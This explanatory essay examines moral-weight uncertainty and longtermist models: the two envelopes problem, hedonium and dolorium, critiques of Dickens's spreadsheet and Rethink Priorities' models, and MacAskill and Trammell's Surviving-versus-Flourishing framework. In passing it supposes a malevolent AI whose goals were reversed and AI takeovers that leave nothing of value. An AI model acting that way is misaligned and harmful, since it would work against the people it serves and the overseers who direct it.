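| | If a digital mind is worth 0.01 humans | If a digital mind is worth 100 humans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digital mind, in human units | 0.01 | 100 | about 50 |
| One human, in digital units | 100 | 0.01 | about 50 |

The two rows express the same beliefs. Counting in human units makes the stakes larger if digital minds matter more, and counting in digital units does the reverse, so switching units changes the relative weight of the two possibilities by a factor of 10,000. One could average the logarithms instead, which makes the two beings equal in either unit. But the result would not be an expected value, and it would be undefined if one of the possible values were zero.

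Holden Karnofsky ran into the problem in 2018 while deciding how the grant-maker Open Philanthropy should divide its money. If there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all, its expected weight is 0.5% of a human's. Helping 300,000 chickens is then better than helping 1,000 humans. But if value is measured in chickens instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomically large number of them, and helping the humans is far better. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

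Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts but not when it is about values. Suppose everyone agrees that what matters is the firing rate of certain pleasure-related neurons. Scientists have measured a human's rate as 1 and think two elephants together have a rate of either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. The elephants' expected total is 1.25, and the ranking doesn't reverse because the human's rate stays fixed. Now suppose instead that one moral view values animals by their number of neurons and another values every animal equally. No fact determines how to scale the two views against each other. Multiplying all the values in the first view by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations, but the averages go from favouring the elephants, 1.25 to 1, to favouring the human, about 500 to 251.

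The most developed solution is to measure every being's value in human units. In *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* (2024), Shiller argues that we know from experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and no discovery about chickens or neurons would make it feel worse. The human value is therefore fixed, and all the uncertainty is about the other being's value. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024), Michael St. Jules extends a similar argument to artificial systems. He adds that animal units fail if an animal might have no moral value, because a human would then be worth infinitely many of them. The same problem applies to digital minds, which may well not be conscious. Shiller is more hesitant and would not simply extend the method to non-biological systems.

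A human who followed this advice while unsure how aliens feel would conclude that aliens matter more in expectation, while an equally uncertain alien would conclude that humans do. St. Jules's answer to this awkward symmetry is that the two have different evidence, since each knows only one kind of experience from the inside. But the method can also raise a mind's expected worth just because we are less certain about it. If the possible weights of a digital mind widen from between 0.01 and 100 to between 0.0001 and 10,000, its expected worth rises from 50 humans to 5,000 without any new evidence in its favour.

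A prior over how intense experience can be would limit this effect. If experiences have a maximum intensity and human experience is close to it, a digital mind cannot be worth 100 humans. One commenter on Shiller's post noted that nobody seems to have worked out such a prior, and suspected that trying to makes no sense because there is no common unit to have a prior over.

Fixing the value of a human life does not solve the two envelopes problem when theories disagree about what is valuable in that life. St. Jules gives the example of someone who is unsure whether a certain pain matters twice as much as a certain unmet preference or half as much. Both belong to the same human, so the problem recurs within the human life used as the unit. Shiller thinks that two theories can share a scale if they value something, such as simple pleasures, for the same reasons. That works for closely related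 theories, but it is hard to see what a theory based on pleasure and a theory based on rights would both value for the same reasons.

Another option is to give each theory an equal range, with 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. Tomasik reports that this values one human and two elephants equally, but he doubts the rule in general. In the digital example, the result depends on how many minds of each kind exist. One human and one digital mind count equally, but when one kind is far more numerous, the rule in effect adopts that kind's unit. With one human and a million digital minds, the human counts for about 50 digital minds, and with a million humans and one digital mind, the digital mind counts for about 50 humans.

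Tomasik prefers a moral parliament, in which representatives of each view get a share of the resources and bargain with each other. Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money among several worldviews instead of scoring every grant on one scale. Dividing resources this way is sensible for a budget, but it doesn't produce an expected value for a future, and the shares themselves are a matter of judgement. The philosopher Gustafsson has shown that several rules that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory considered.

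In comparisons between whole futures, the choice of unit changes which future ranks higher only when the uncertainty about moral weight is wide compared with the gap in population. Suppose there are 10,000 digital minds for every human, and each is equally likely to be worth 0.01 or 100 humans. In expected value, the digital minds are ahead by about 500,000 to 1 in human units and 200 to 1 in digital units. If each is equally likely to be worth a millionth of a human or a million humans, the digital minds are ahead by about 5 billion to 1 in human units, but the humans are ahead by about 50 to 1 in digital units.

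### When more beings make the future worse

All of these comparisons assume that the lives are good on balance. If average welfare is negative, each additional being makes the future worse, so a population of 10^58 counts against it. The expected average can also be much closer to zero than any of the possible averages. For example, a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −1 gives an expected average of +0.2. If the bad outcome is −2 instead, the expected average is −0.2, and the future is bad in expectation rather than good.

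Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, criticises longtermists for assuming that human expansion into space would be very good. The arguments for this assumption are that violence and poverty have declined, people tend to want good more than harm, and technology gives them more power to get what they want. On the other side, humanity's treatment of farmed animals suggests what might happen to small, strange minds with no political power. Future agents might also create suffering deliberately, such as by threatening to torture simulated people to extract resources from a rival. Anthis gave each argument a subjective weight and combined these weights, or other people's, in several ways. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive, and almost none were highly positive.

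These percentages describe how subjective guesses behave under different methods of combining them, so they are not probabilities that the future will be bad. Anthis tells readers to take them with "golf balls of salt". They do show that someone can survey the arguments carefully without arriving at the large positive number that most population estimates assume. Caviola and Saad's respondents were more hopeful, but their question covered only the first ten years after the first digital mind. Their median forecast for digital welfare was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), though 20% of those who answered expected a negative balance. Optimists thought developers would design minds to enjoy their work, while pessimists pointed to painful training and to users who would treat the minds as tools.

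The most extreme version of the problem concerns hedonium and dolorium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much happiness or suffering, respectively, as possible per unit of energy. If a joule of each has equal and opposite value, the future is good in expectation whenever hedonium is expected to receive more energy than dolorium. Anthis mentions ratios of dolorium's value to hedonium's from −1:1 to −100:1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a civilisation fills its territory with hedonium and a 1% chance that it fills it with dolorium. At equal and opposite values, the expected value is 0.10 − 0.01, or +0.09 of the value of a hedonium-filled territory. It falls to zero if dolorium counts ten times as much as hedonium, and to 0.10 − 1.00, or −0.90, if it counts a hundred times as much.

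The ratio compares how much happiness and how much suffering a joule can produce. Some people think it must be 1:1 by definition, because one can always choose units in which happiness and suffering are equal, but that choice doesn't make a joule produce equal amounts of both. Anthis also sets one unit of value equal to one unit of disvalue, and treats the rest as a question of how much of each a given amount of energy yields.

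Human experience suggests that suffering is stronger than pleasure. Few people would accept a day of the worst pain in exchange for a day of the greatest pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but can't gain as much per second from any single meal or mating. A designer would have no such reason to make pain stronger, and could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. This seriously weakens the inference from human pain to dolorium, but it does not establish a ratio of 1:1, since nobody knows how much energy either state would take.

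Part of the dispute is moral, and the two envelopes problem arises again there. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies of a painful cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's happiness outweighed his suffering ten to one, while someone who gives suffering more weight thinks the reverse. On the first view, the happiness can be set at +10 and the suffering at −1. If the happiness is also +10 on the second view, the suffering is −100, and an equal mix of the two views gives Jim's life a value of −40.5. If the suffering is instead −1 on both views, the happiness is only +0.1 on the second, and the mix gives +4.05.

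## What did line-by-line checks of two published models find?

Readers have published detailed checks of two models that rank ways of doing good by combining population, value per being and probability. Michael Dickens published the first, a spreadsheet, in 2016 to help decide where to donate. Rethink Priorities released the second, a software tool, in 2023, and Dickens helped design it.

### Dickens's spreadsheet

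*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016) compares charities that work on poverty, farmed animals and AI safety. The unit is the direct benefit of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, so a score of 10 means ten times as much good for the same money. For most inputs, the user enters a low and a high value, and should be 80% confident that the truth lies between them. The spreadsheet then pulls the resulting estimate towards a prior, a belief about how effective such charities usually are.

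With Dickens's best guesses, animal advocacy scored about 20,000 and AI safety research about 10,000. Persuading AI researchers to care about animals, in the hope that a powerful AI would then care about them too, scored highest at about 100,000. These scores came mostly from effects on the far future. Dickens reasoned that advocacy changes how people think about animals in the long term, making a future civilisation more likely to be kind to all sentient beings. Before the estimates were adjusted toward a prior, the one for AI safety was about 100 times the one for animal advocacy, but it was also much more uncertain, so the adjustment reduced it more.

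The far-future part of the spreadsheet lists scenarios with their probabilities and the welfare of the beings in them. These are some of the values that Dickens first entered:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that biological life fills the universe | 0.4 |
| Probability that civilisation stays on Earth | 0.2 |
| Probability of factory farming | 0.3 |
| Probability that wild-animal suffering spreads | 0.4 |
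| Probability of hedonium | 0.05 |
| Probability of dolorium | 0.01 |
| Humans per star | 10^11 |
| Welfare of hedonium using as much energy as a human brain | 1,000 |
| Welfare of one insect, after an adjustment for sentience | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |

### Shulman's comments

Carl Shulman, who later wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* with Bostrom, checked the inputs one by one in the comments. The hedonium figure was the clearest mistake. Dividing 1,000 by 0.04 implies that hedonium using as much energy as one human brain is worth only 25,000 insects. But a human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, while a honeybee's has almost a million and most insects have far fewer. Shulman put the ratio at about a million.

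If energy use is proportional to the number of neurons, the energy for one human brain could run a million insect brains. At 0.04 each, their welfare adds up to 40,000, which is 40 times the figure for hedonium. Yet nothing should produce more happiness per unit of energy than hedonium. Another commenter pointed out that the two inputs therefore contradict each other, since one could always arrange the matter as insect brains instead. Dickens agreed that it was "pretty clearly a mistake".

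The two numbers cannot both be right, but the contradiction does not show which one to change. Raising hedonium's value to 40,000 would remove the contradiction, as would lowering an insect's welfare to 0.001. Shulman thought hedonium's value should be far higher than 40,000, because a designer could replace ordinary insect life with continuous peak experience and run it on hardware much more efficient than a brain.

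Shulman also objected to the 10^11 people per star, a density near the bottom of the published range. A civilisation that spread across the universe at that density would leave almost all of the available energy unused. If digital minds used even a tiny fraction of that energy, they would outnumber the people. At Newberry's 20 watts per digital mind, 10^11 minds would need 2 × 10^12 watts, about one part in 200 trillion of the Sun's output.

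Dickens first replied that nobody should be much more than 90% confident that far-future humans won't be biological. Shulman answered that this was beside the point, because the spreadsheet allowed for a universe full of biological life or one full of machine minds, but not for a universe with both. Dickens conceded this too.

Dickens also gave substantial probabilities to factory farming and the spread of wild-animal suffering, but none to happy pets, farms where animals flourish, or ecosystems engineered for high welfare. These omissions make a biological future look worse than it should. Shulman also found the 0.3 probability of factory farming "bizarrely high", because a civilisation that could settle galaxies could get the same food and taste far more cheaply without animals.

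Another objection was that Dickens had made dolorium too likely, at a fifth the probability of hedonium. Shulman doubted that people would be anywhere near that likely to aim for the worst possible world. Dickens cut the ratio to a fiftieth, keeping some probability for a malevolent AI, such as one whose goals had accidentally been reversed. If dolorium is ten times as bad as hedonium is good, and the probability of hedonium stays at 0.05, this cut raises the net expected value of the two scenarios from −0.05 to +0.04 times the value of a hedonium-filled universe.

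Another reader noticed that the spreadsheet had no entry for extinction in the far future. The reader took a constant risk of one in 10,000 per year from available estimates, which makes the chance of surviving for a million years about 4 × 10^-44. Dickens replied that the annual risk would fall as civilisation spread to more planets. For example, the total risk between years 1,000 and 10,000 might be the same as between years 100 and 1,000.

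The reader then calculated the chance of still existing, averaged over the next 10^11 years. It is about 0.3 if every tenfold stretch of time carries a 10% risk of extinction, and about 0.0007 if the risk is 50%. Both results are correct, and they differ by a factor of more than 400. Dickens thought even a large change of this kind would have little effect on the final scores, because the prior leaves little difference between a future worth 10^54 and one worth 10^55.

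### What reversed the ranking

On 6 June 2016, Dickens announced that the top result was wrong because a simple arithmetic error had thrown off the raw estimate for spreading values among AI researchers by several orders of magnitude. After the correction, this option came out slightly worse than AI safety research, so its score must have fallen from about 100,000 to a little under 10,000. The prior had shrunk the error to about one order of magnitude, which may have made it harder to notice.

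Shulman had questioned some of the assumptions behind this option, such as that AI developers who cared about animals would certainly prevent factory farming, but he had not questioned the multiplication. The error could easily have affected where money was donated. Before finding it, Dickens had named three organisations whose work might count as this kind of advocacy, and thought it plausible that one of them would get the next major donation.

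Animal advocacy's lead over AI safety depended on a single assumption about hedonium. Animal advocacy had come out about twice as good as AI safety, but Dickens had assumed that it makes a "hedonium shockwave" more likely, in which a civilisation spreads outwards and turns whatever it reaches into hedonium. Without that assumption, AI safety research comes out about three times as good as The Humane League, the animal charity in the comparison, which is a sixfold change. Keeping the assumption but denying that a hedonium shockwave would be good puts AI safety ahead by a factor of two.

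Shulman had another reason to doubt the link between advocacy and hedonium. Dickens expected that people who don't care about tiny minds would not bother to fill the universe with happy ones, but such people would have no reason to create miserable ones either. More concern for small minds should therefore make both hedonium and dolorium more likely, or more efficient, and Shulman saw no reason to expect an effect on hedonium alone.

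Dickens's comparisons of near-term effects were much more robust. The original estimate valued a day of suffering for a caged hen at a third of a day of human suffering. Campaigns against cages ranked above malaria nets until that figure fell to about 1/10,000, more than 3,000 times lower.

### Rethink Priorities' model

Rethink Priorities built its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM) to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range of values for each input. The software then draws a random value from each range, calculates a result, and repeats this 150,000 times. In each simulation, a project to reduce existential risk may avert a catastrophe, do nothing, or backfire and cause one.

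By default, the CCM counts effects only up to the year 3023 and limits the population to what Earth can support. If the user chooses a later year, civilisation eventually spreads to other stars at a constant speed in every direction. The user can set that speed, the density of stars in space and the population per star. The settled region is a sphere, so its population grows with the cube of time, and adding up the population over all the years contributes one more power. If expansion begins immediately and each star fills up as soon as settlers arrive, the total is

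life-years = (π/3) × d × n × v³ × T⁴

where d is the number of stars per unit of volume, n is the population per star, v is the speed of expansion and T is the time until extinction. Doubling d or n doubles the total, but doubling v multiplies it by 8 and doubling T multiplies it by 16.

This is why Rethink Priorities found that speed and survival time matter most, and that other factors, such as the value of individual lives, make little difference. But how much each factor matters depends on the ranges that users enter as well as on the exponents. Published estimates of population per star run from 10^9 to 10^29. For speed alone to produce a spread that wide, it would have to range from about 65 metres per second, the speed of a fast train, to the speed of light.

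The CCM also assumes that future beings have the same welfare as people today. The team thought this was probably pessimistic, but kept it because changing it made little difference to the overall pattern of results.

### The dispute over the defaults

One commenter objected that the defaults greatly underestimate what a technologically mature civilisation could do with hedonium, dismantled stars and probes travelling near the speed of light. The commenter thought that other sources produce more than 10^20 times as much value as biological humans, and that the model would therefore undervalue long-term work by more than that factor.

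The defaults do count very few lives. If Earth supports 11 billion people until 3023, the model counts 1.1 × 10^13 life-years, or about 10^11 lives of a century each. This is too low by a factor of 10^20 only if the future would hold about 10^31 lives. Both of Bostrom's totals are larger than that, while Newberry's 10^30 and Greaves and MacAskill's 10^24 are smaller. The commenter imagined an even larger future, worth 10^70 happy human lives.

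The team agreed that the model underestimates the value of the far future, but replied that users can change most of what the commenter disliked. Users can move the cutoff, raise the speed of expansion, and assume that every brown dwarf is settled and that a quintillion minds live around each star. They can enter a larger population to represent minds that run faster than ours. They cannot make the population grow faster than the cube of time, and the model breaks down over the longest periods. The team wrote of the starting values, "Whatever defaults we picked would be controversial."

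The commenter accepted that the model was flexible but pointed out that Rethink Priorities planned to use it to assess its own research projects. The commenter also limited the factor of 10^20 to comparisons with the near-term benefits that the model counts. Work on poverty or animal welfare has long-term effects too, which the CCM leaves out, so the true gap between the two kinds of work is smaller.

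A second commenter questioned the figure of 10^70 lives. At 10 billion people per century, reaching it would take 10^60 centuries, which would require an extinction risk of about 10^-60 per century. The first commenter replied that the risk would be practically zero once technology matured, and that the population would be far larger. A larger population would shorten the time needed, but even Newberry's 10^44 digital lives per century would take 10^26 centuries (10^28 years) to reach 10^70, whereas Bostrom assumes that stars shine for about 32 billion years.

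The 3023 cutoff was a compromise. When another reader objected that 1,000 years was far too short for a longtermist and several times too long for a common-sense case for reducing existential risk, the team replied that its members had been divided. With this cutoff, a project against natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as two AI safety projects, even though the risk of extinction from natural causes is tiny. The team explained that, over 1,000 years, much of the value of preventing natural disasters comes from smaller catastrophes that kill many people without ending humanity.

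The team advised users to put "very little trust" in the default settings for projects. It had hoped to supply authoritative numbers, but its members could not agree on them. One reader warned that many users would keep the defaults anyway. The team accepted the criticism and suggested offering several sets of defaults to reflect different views.

### Errors and disagreements

Readers also found errors in the CCM unrelated to their views about the future. For cash transfers, the software showed a median cost of $1.54 per DALY averted (a DALY is a year of healthy life lost), but 90% of simulations fell between $406.38 and $888.91. A median cannot lie outside the middle 90% of results. The team guessed that the software was showing the median number of DALYs averted per $1,000 under the wrong label. That would make the median cost about $649 per DALY ($1,000 divided by 1.54), which is inside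 the range.

Another reader asked why a project to improve how shrimp are slaughtered was preventing suffering that lasted only 0.00000082 to 0.000071 hours. The team found a mistake in converting years to hours. Multiplying both figures by the 8,766 hours in a year gives about 26 seconds to 37 minutes, the range the team had intended. That was still below an earlier Rethink Priorities estimate the reader had cited, of about three hours of disabling pain, and the team said it would have to look into the difference.

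The number of simulations caused a less obvious problem. When users allowed a long future, the average result could be positive in one run and negative in the next. One commenter suggested that a project might have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. At those odds, a run of 150,000 simulations would include only 1.5 successes on average, and more than a fifth of runs would include none. Rethink Priorities reports that the average stabilizes after billions of simulations. Dickens later wrote code that can calculate some results without random sampling.

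Checking could expose these errors because each broke a rule that everyone involved accepted, as Dickens's hedonium figure did. Choosing 3023 as the cutoff breaks no such rule, since a longtermist and someone who cares mainly about the next few generations can both fully understand the model and still want different cutoffs.

Checking a model can only partly fix a missing scenario. Once Shulman had described a universe with some biological life and far more machine life, Dickens could see that the spreadsheet needed it. But adding a scenario means giving it a probability, and a modeller can't work out from the omission alone whether that probability should be 5% or 50%.

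A single input can also raise both kinds of problem. The CCM's template for a large AI safety project assumed that spending at least $8 billion would have only a 3% chance of success. One reader thought it strange that this project was more likely to have no effect than a much smaller one, and the team agreed with the reasoning. Another thought $8 billion should achieve more. The team disagreed, because the technical problems might be too hard for money to solve and the political ones seemed daunting.

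### From the CCM to the Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities later developed models that combine several moral views. It updated its Moral Parliament tool (*2025 results*, 2025), and in May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which draws on this work to divide donations among other funds. The first round distributed more than $700,000 (*Cross-Cause Fund*). The new model divides the future into six periods, the last of which begins after 500 years, and combines 14 worldviews, each a set of moral and empirical assumptions with its own credence.

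The new model can give the far future much more weight than the CCM did by default. In a worked example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, funds that reduce extinction risk have effects of about 10^32 life-years in the last period alone. That is about 10^19 times the life-years that the CCM counts for all of humanity by default, close to the factor in dispute in 2023. Even after the example multiplies effects in that period by 0.1, the biosecurity fund Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10^31, compared with 20,024 for the global health fund GiveWell. The multiplier would have to fall to about 2 × 10^-28 for the two scores to be equal.

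The ranking also reverses if a user who distrusts extreme successes chooses a setting that gives less and less weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile of a fund's simulated results but counts the worst outcomes in full. Sentinel Bio's score then falls to −5.18 × 10^29, while GiveWell's falls only to 19,796. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the threshold as a judgement call and acknowledges that a different one would have produced different results.

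The Cross-Cause Fund uses 14 worldviews, so it does not have to rely on any one of these settings. Five of the worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, ignore all effects more than 100 years away, while others count the far future. The team still has to decide how much credence each worldview gets.

Readers have continued to find mistakes. One asked how Rethink Priorities got its range of 3.6 to 22 hens helped per dollar spent on cage-free campaigns, and a researcher found that the 22 was a typo for 29. Other numbers have no calculation to check. The model reduces the value of work outside AI safety by 40%, because AI might cause a catastrophe or make that work irrelevant. A member of the team chose this figure after informally asking several people, and reported that raising it to 90% would not direct much more money to AI safety. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*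 says that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible, and that a detailed sensitivity analysis is still in preparation.

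## Do the numbers favour preventing catastrophe or improving the futures that survive?

Users of Rethink Priorities' model had to choose a population per star before comparing anything across the far future. A model from the research group Forethought avoids this choice by measuring every future as a fraction of the best one humanity could realistically reach. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), William MacAskill and Phil Trammell use it to examine whether people who care about the long-term future should try to prevent existential catastrophes or improve the futures in which none happens. They conclude that the two deserve comparable priority, though the guesses behind this conclusion allow a much wider range of answers.

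### Surviving and Flourishing

In the model, the expected value of the future is roughly

V ≈ S × F

S, or Surviving, is the probability that no event by 2100 more or less guarantees a future of near-zero value. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive in this sense. Extinction has a value of zero, and the best feasible future has a value of 100%. The best feasible future is one good enough that the modeller gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance to a better one. "Near-zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a takeover by AIs that create nothing of value counts against S even if some humans live through it.

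MacAskill and Trammell ignore value before 2100 and assume that nobody today can change the risk of catastrophe in later centuries. That later risk reduces the value of every option by the same factor, so it cancels when comparing options. The size of the future also cancels, because they measure value as a percentage of the best feasible future, whether that future holds 10^30 lives or 10^58.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, explains that a future is worth 10% if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. F can therefore be low even if the future is pleasant. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse adds that a future worth only 10^-5 of the best one could still be wildly better than the world today.

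A modeller can lower F without becoming more pessimistic, because the upper tail of the distribution sets the 100% mark. Suppose most futures are worth about 10 units and the 99.99th centile is 100, so F is 10%. The modeller then reads about hedonium and decides that one future in a thousand would be worth 10,000 units. The expected value doubles to 20, but the 99.99th centile rises to 10,000, so F falls to 0.2%.

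An even rarer future has the opposite effect. If one future in 100,000 is worth 100 million units, it lies beyond the 99.99th centile, so the 100% mark stays at 100 units. But it adds 1,000 units to the expected value, so F rises to about 1,000%. The commenter OscarD raised this possibility under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay. MacAskill and Trammell allow single futures to be worth more than 100%, but they treat 100% as the ceiling for F.

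A fatter tail can also cause a good future to be classed as a catastrophe. If value grows in proportion to resources, a happy civilisation that never leaves the Solar System has far less than 0.1% of the value of one that fills the reachable universe. Anything that locked us into the smaller civilisation before 2100 would therefore count as a failure to survive. MacAskill and Trammell admit that their dividing line is awkward, since some AI takeovers and coups count against S and others against F, but they could not find a better one.

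### How much is there to gain?

With S at 80% and F at 10%, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08 of the best feasible future. Raising S by one percentage point increases that to 0.081, while raising F by one point increases it to 0.088, a gain 8 times as large.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in the two shortfalls. S is 20 points short of certainty, so a 1% cut raises it by 0.2 points and adds 0.0002 to the value of the future. F is 90 points short of its ceiling, so a 1% cut raises it by 0.9 points and adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much.

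The first ratio is S divided by F. The second is the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against flourishing, here 4 × 9. Both ratios are above 1 whenever S is greater than F. The table also includes the three pairs of values that the paper uses to mark out a reasonable range.

| S | F | One point of F relative to one point of S | 1% cut in F's shortfall relative to 1% cut in S's |
|---|---|---|---|
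| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

In the last row, the change of measure alone multiplies the ratio by 99. A 1% cut in F's shortfall is nearly a whole percentage point, whereas a 1% cut in S's is a hundredth of a point. The second measure is only a fair basis for comparison if the same effort closes the same share of a large gap as of a small one. (The gains printed for this row in the original are for closing each gap completely, not by 1%, but the ratio is the same.)

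Given their uncertainty, MacAskill and Trammell settle on a scale ratio of about 100, but their three rows support a smaller number. If each row is equally likely, closing S's gap completely would add 0.059 of the best feasible future on average, and closing F's gap would add 0.736, about 12 times as much. The ratio of 9,801 barely affects these averages because it comes mainly from the small gain left on survival (0.0001). The gain available from F in that row is 0.98, only three times the gain from F in the first row.

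MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that anyone who gives some probability to the extreme ratios might expect a ratio above their median estimate. The average of the three ratios is indeed higher, at about 3,400 against a median of 361. But someone choosing between two kinds of work should compare the expected gain from each, and the ratio of those gains is 12. This calculation assumes that the best feasible future is worth the same amount in every row.

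### Neglectedness and tractability

A large problem may still be a poor target if many people already work on it or if nobody can make progress. MacAskill and Trammell therefore multiply scale by neglectedness and tractability. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, but 10 to 100 times less tractable.

One argument that improving surviving futures is more neglected than preventing catastrophe is that people badly want to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so cutting the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points should be worth $10,000 per person, or well over $1 trillion for the country. Nobody expects the country to spend that much, but clear warnings could prompt some of that spending. There is no similar demand for ensuring that people thousands of years from now avoid a subtle moral mistake.

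Rohin Shah questioned this in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill's post announcing the series. Shah pointed out that people spend more on local sports teams than on anti-ageing research, although ageing kills nearly everyone. MacAskill replied that people care much more about dying in the next ten years, so a high existential risk would require AI developers and politicians to fail catastrophically at pursuing their own interests. Another commenter, David Mathers, objected that this doesn't follow, because stopping is of little use to one company if a more optimistic rival carries on. If Mathers is right, the demand for survival may never turn into action, and Surviving could stay more neglected than MacAskill expects.

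They regard tractability as the weakest part of their case for improving the futures that survive. Rights for AIs and rules for settling space usually need laws or treaties, whereas a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment. Work on distant problems may also prove irrelevant by the time they arrive. But AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade earlier, until research and new organisations changed that.

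Multiplying the three ranges gives:

- Lowest: 1.9 × 10 ÷ 100 = 0.19, so work on Surviving is about five times better.
- Highest: 9,801 × 100 ÷ 10 = about 98,000, in favour of Flourishing.

"Comparable priority" understates a range that covers nearly six orders of magnitude and mostly favours Flourishing. If every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely, and the three factors are independent, Surviving comes out ahead only about 2% of the time, and Flourishing is more than ten times better about 80% of the time. The paper's central guesses also favour Flourishing by a factor of about 100, on the view that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel. If the scale ratio of 12 replaces the paper's own figure, the product runs from about 1 to 120, which fits the paper's conclusion better. MacAskill cites doubts about tractability as the reason for not making a stronger claim.

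Those doubts could change the comparison by more than a factor of 100, although MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability rarely varies by much more than that. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of an ordinary problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress, while a single doubling would completely solve one ten times more tractable. This argument is reasonable for problems on which people can make some progress, but if nothing done today has a lasting effect on the quality of the far future, the tractability of Flourishing is zero, and so is the product.

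### Which worlds need rescuing?

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than S × F implies, because a world that needs rescuing is probably in poor shape in other ways. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%.

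Suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The badly run world contributes half of 38%, or 19 percentage points, to the total risk of catastrophe, and the other world contributes half of 2%, or 1 point, so 19 out of every 20 such catastrophes occur in the badly run world. The expected value of the rescued future is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. A percentage point of S is then worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

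The drop is slightly larger because F is the expected value given survival, and the well-run world survives more often, so F is 12% in this example, not 10%. Rescued futures are therefore worth about 6.3 times less than surviving futures on average. Closing F's gap completely would be worth 185 times as much as closing S's, compared with 36 times when the two are independent.

The correlation could also run the other way. The commenter Larks argued that competition between companies and countries has driven much of human progress and also drives the risk from AI. A world under a single ruler might be safer but worse. If we swap the two values of F in the example, so that F is 19% in the dangerous world, a rescued future is worth 18.1% and the ratio falls from 185 to about 20. MacAskill doubted that competition would keep its past benefits after advanced AI, when scientific and economic progress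 would no longer distinguish good societies from bad ones.

Ben West, another commenter, thought that the risk depends mostly on technical questions, such as how hard it is to align AI, which have little to do with how well a society is run. MacAskill answered that a rescue happens only when nobody else has prevented an avoidable catastrophe, which is itself a bad sign about the society. His reply is good, but it supports only the direction of the effect, not its size. The factor of five comes from the invented percentages, and MacAskill called the argument "a bit of a throwaway" in the series.

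MacAskill and Trammell mention a counterargument. If a given amount of computing can do far more than we think, dangerous AI will arrive sooner, but the same computing could also produce more value if we survive. They think the effect on value is weaker, but acknowledge that others may disagree.

### Why might Flourishing be so low?

The case for a low F comes largely from *No Easy Eutopia*, in which Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a rich, free society could still lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake. It might treat digital minds as property, or let whoever reaches other star systems first claim them. It might also fill space with blissful machines that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be an excellent outcome if only pleasure matters but a disaster if friendship and knowledge matter too.

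They illustrate this with a toy model in which value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value halves with every added factor. Dividing that average by the 99.99th percentile gives an F of about 25% for two factors, 5% for five and 0.9% for ten. With S at 80%, the scale ratios are 12, 78 and 450. The essay's summary lists 13 kinds of mistake, but the number of factors depends on how finely one divides the issues, and nobody has a rule for dividing them.

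Their other argument concerns how value grows with resources. On a linear view, such as one that adds up everyone's happiness, twice the resources used equally well produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. If the best use of matter, such as hedonium, is far better than other good uses, a civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy would still fall far short unless it chose that use. On this view, F is roughly the probability that future people find the best use and adopt it almost everywhere.

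On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling, and a small civilisation can get close to it. The essay's "common-sense utopia" has 100 billion people living happily and freely, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. If n such utopias are worth n/(n + 1) of the ceiling, one is worth 50% of it and ten are worth 91%. On a linear view that allows for one utopia around each of the 10^22 reachable stars, a single utopia is worth 10^-22 of the maximum.

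Moorhouse and MacAskill nonetheless argue that most bounded views make a near-best future hard to reach. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost a straight line over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice. A bounded view avoids this only if its ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low.

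Even then, much depends on how the view counts suffering. One version applies the formula to good and bad things separately and subtracts the second result from the first. If there is a utopia around almost every star and an equally intense dystopia around one, the good is worth nearly 100% and the bad −50%, for a total of 50%. With two dystopias, the total is only 33%. On this version, F is low unless the future is almost free of suffering.

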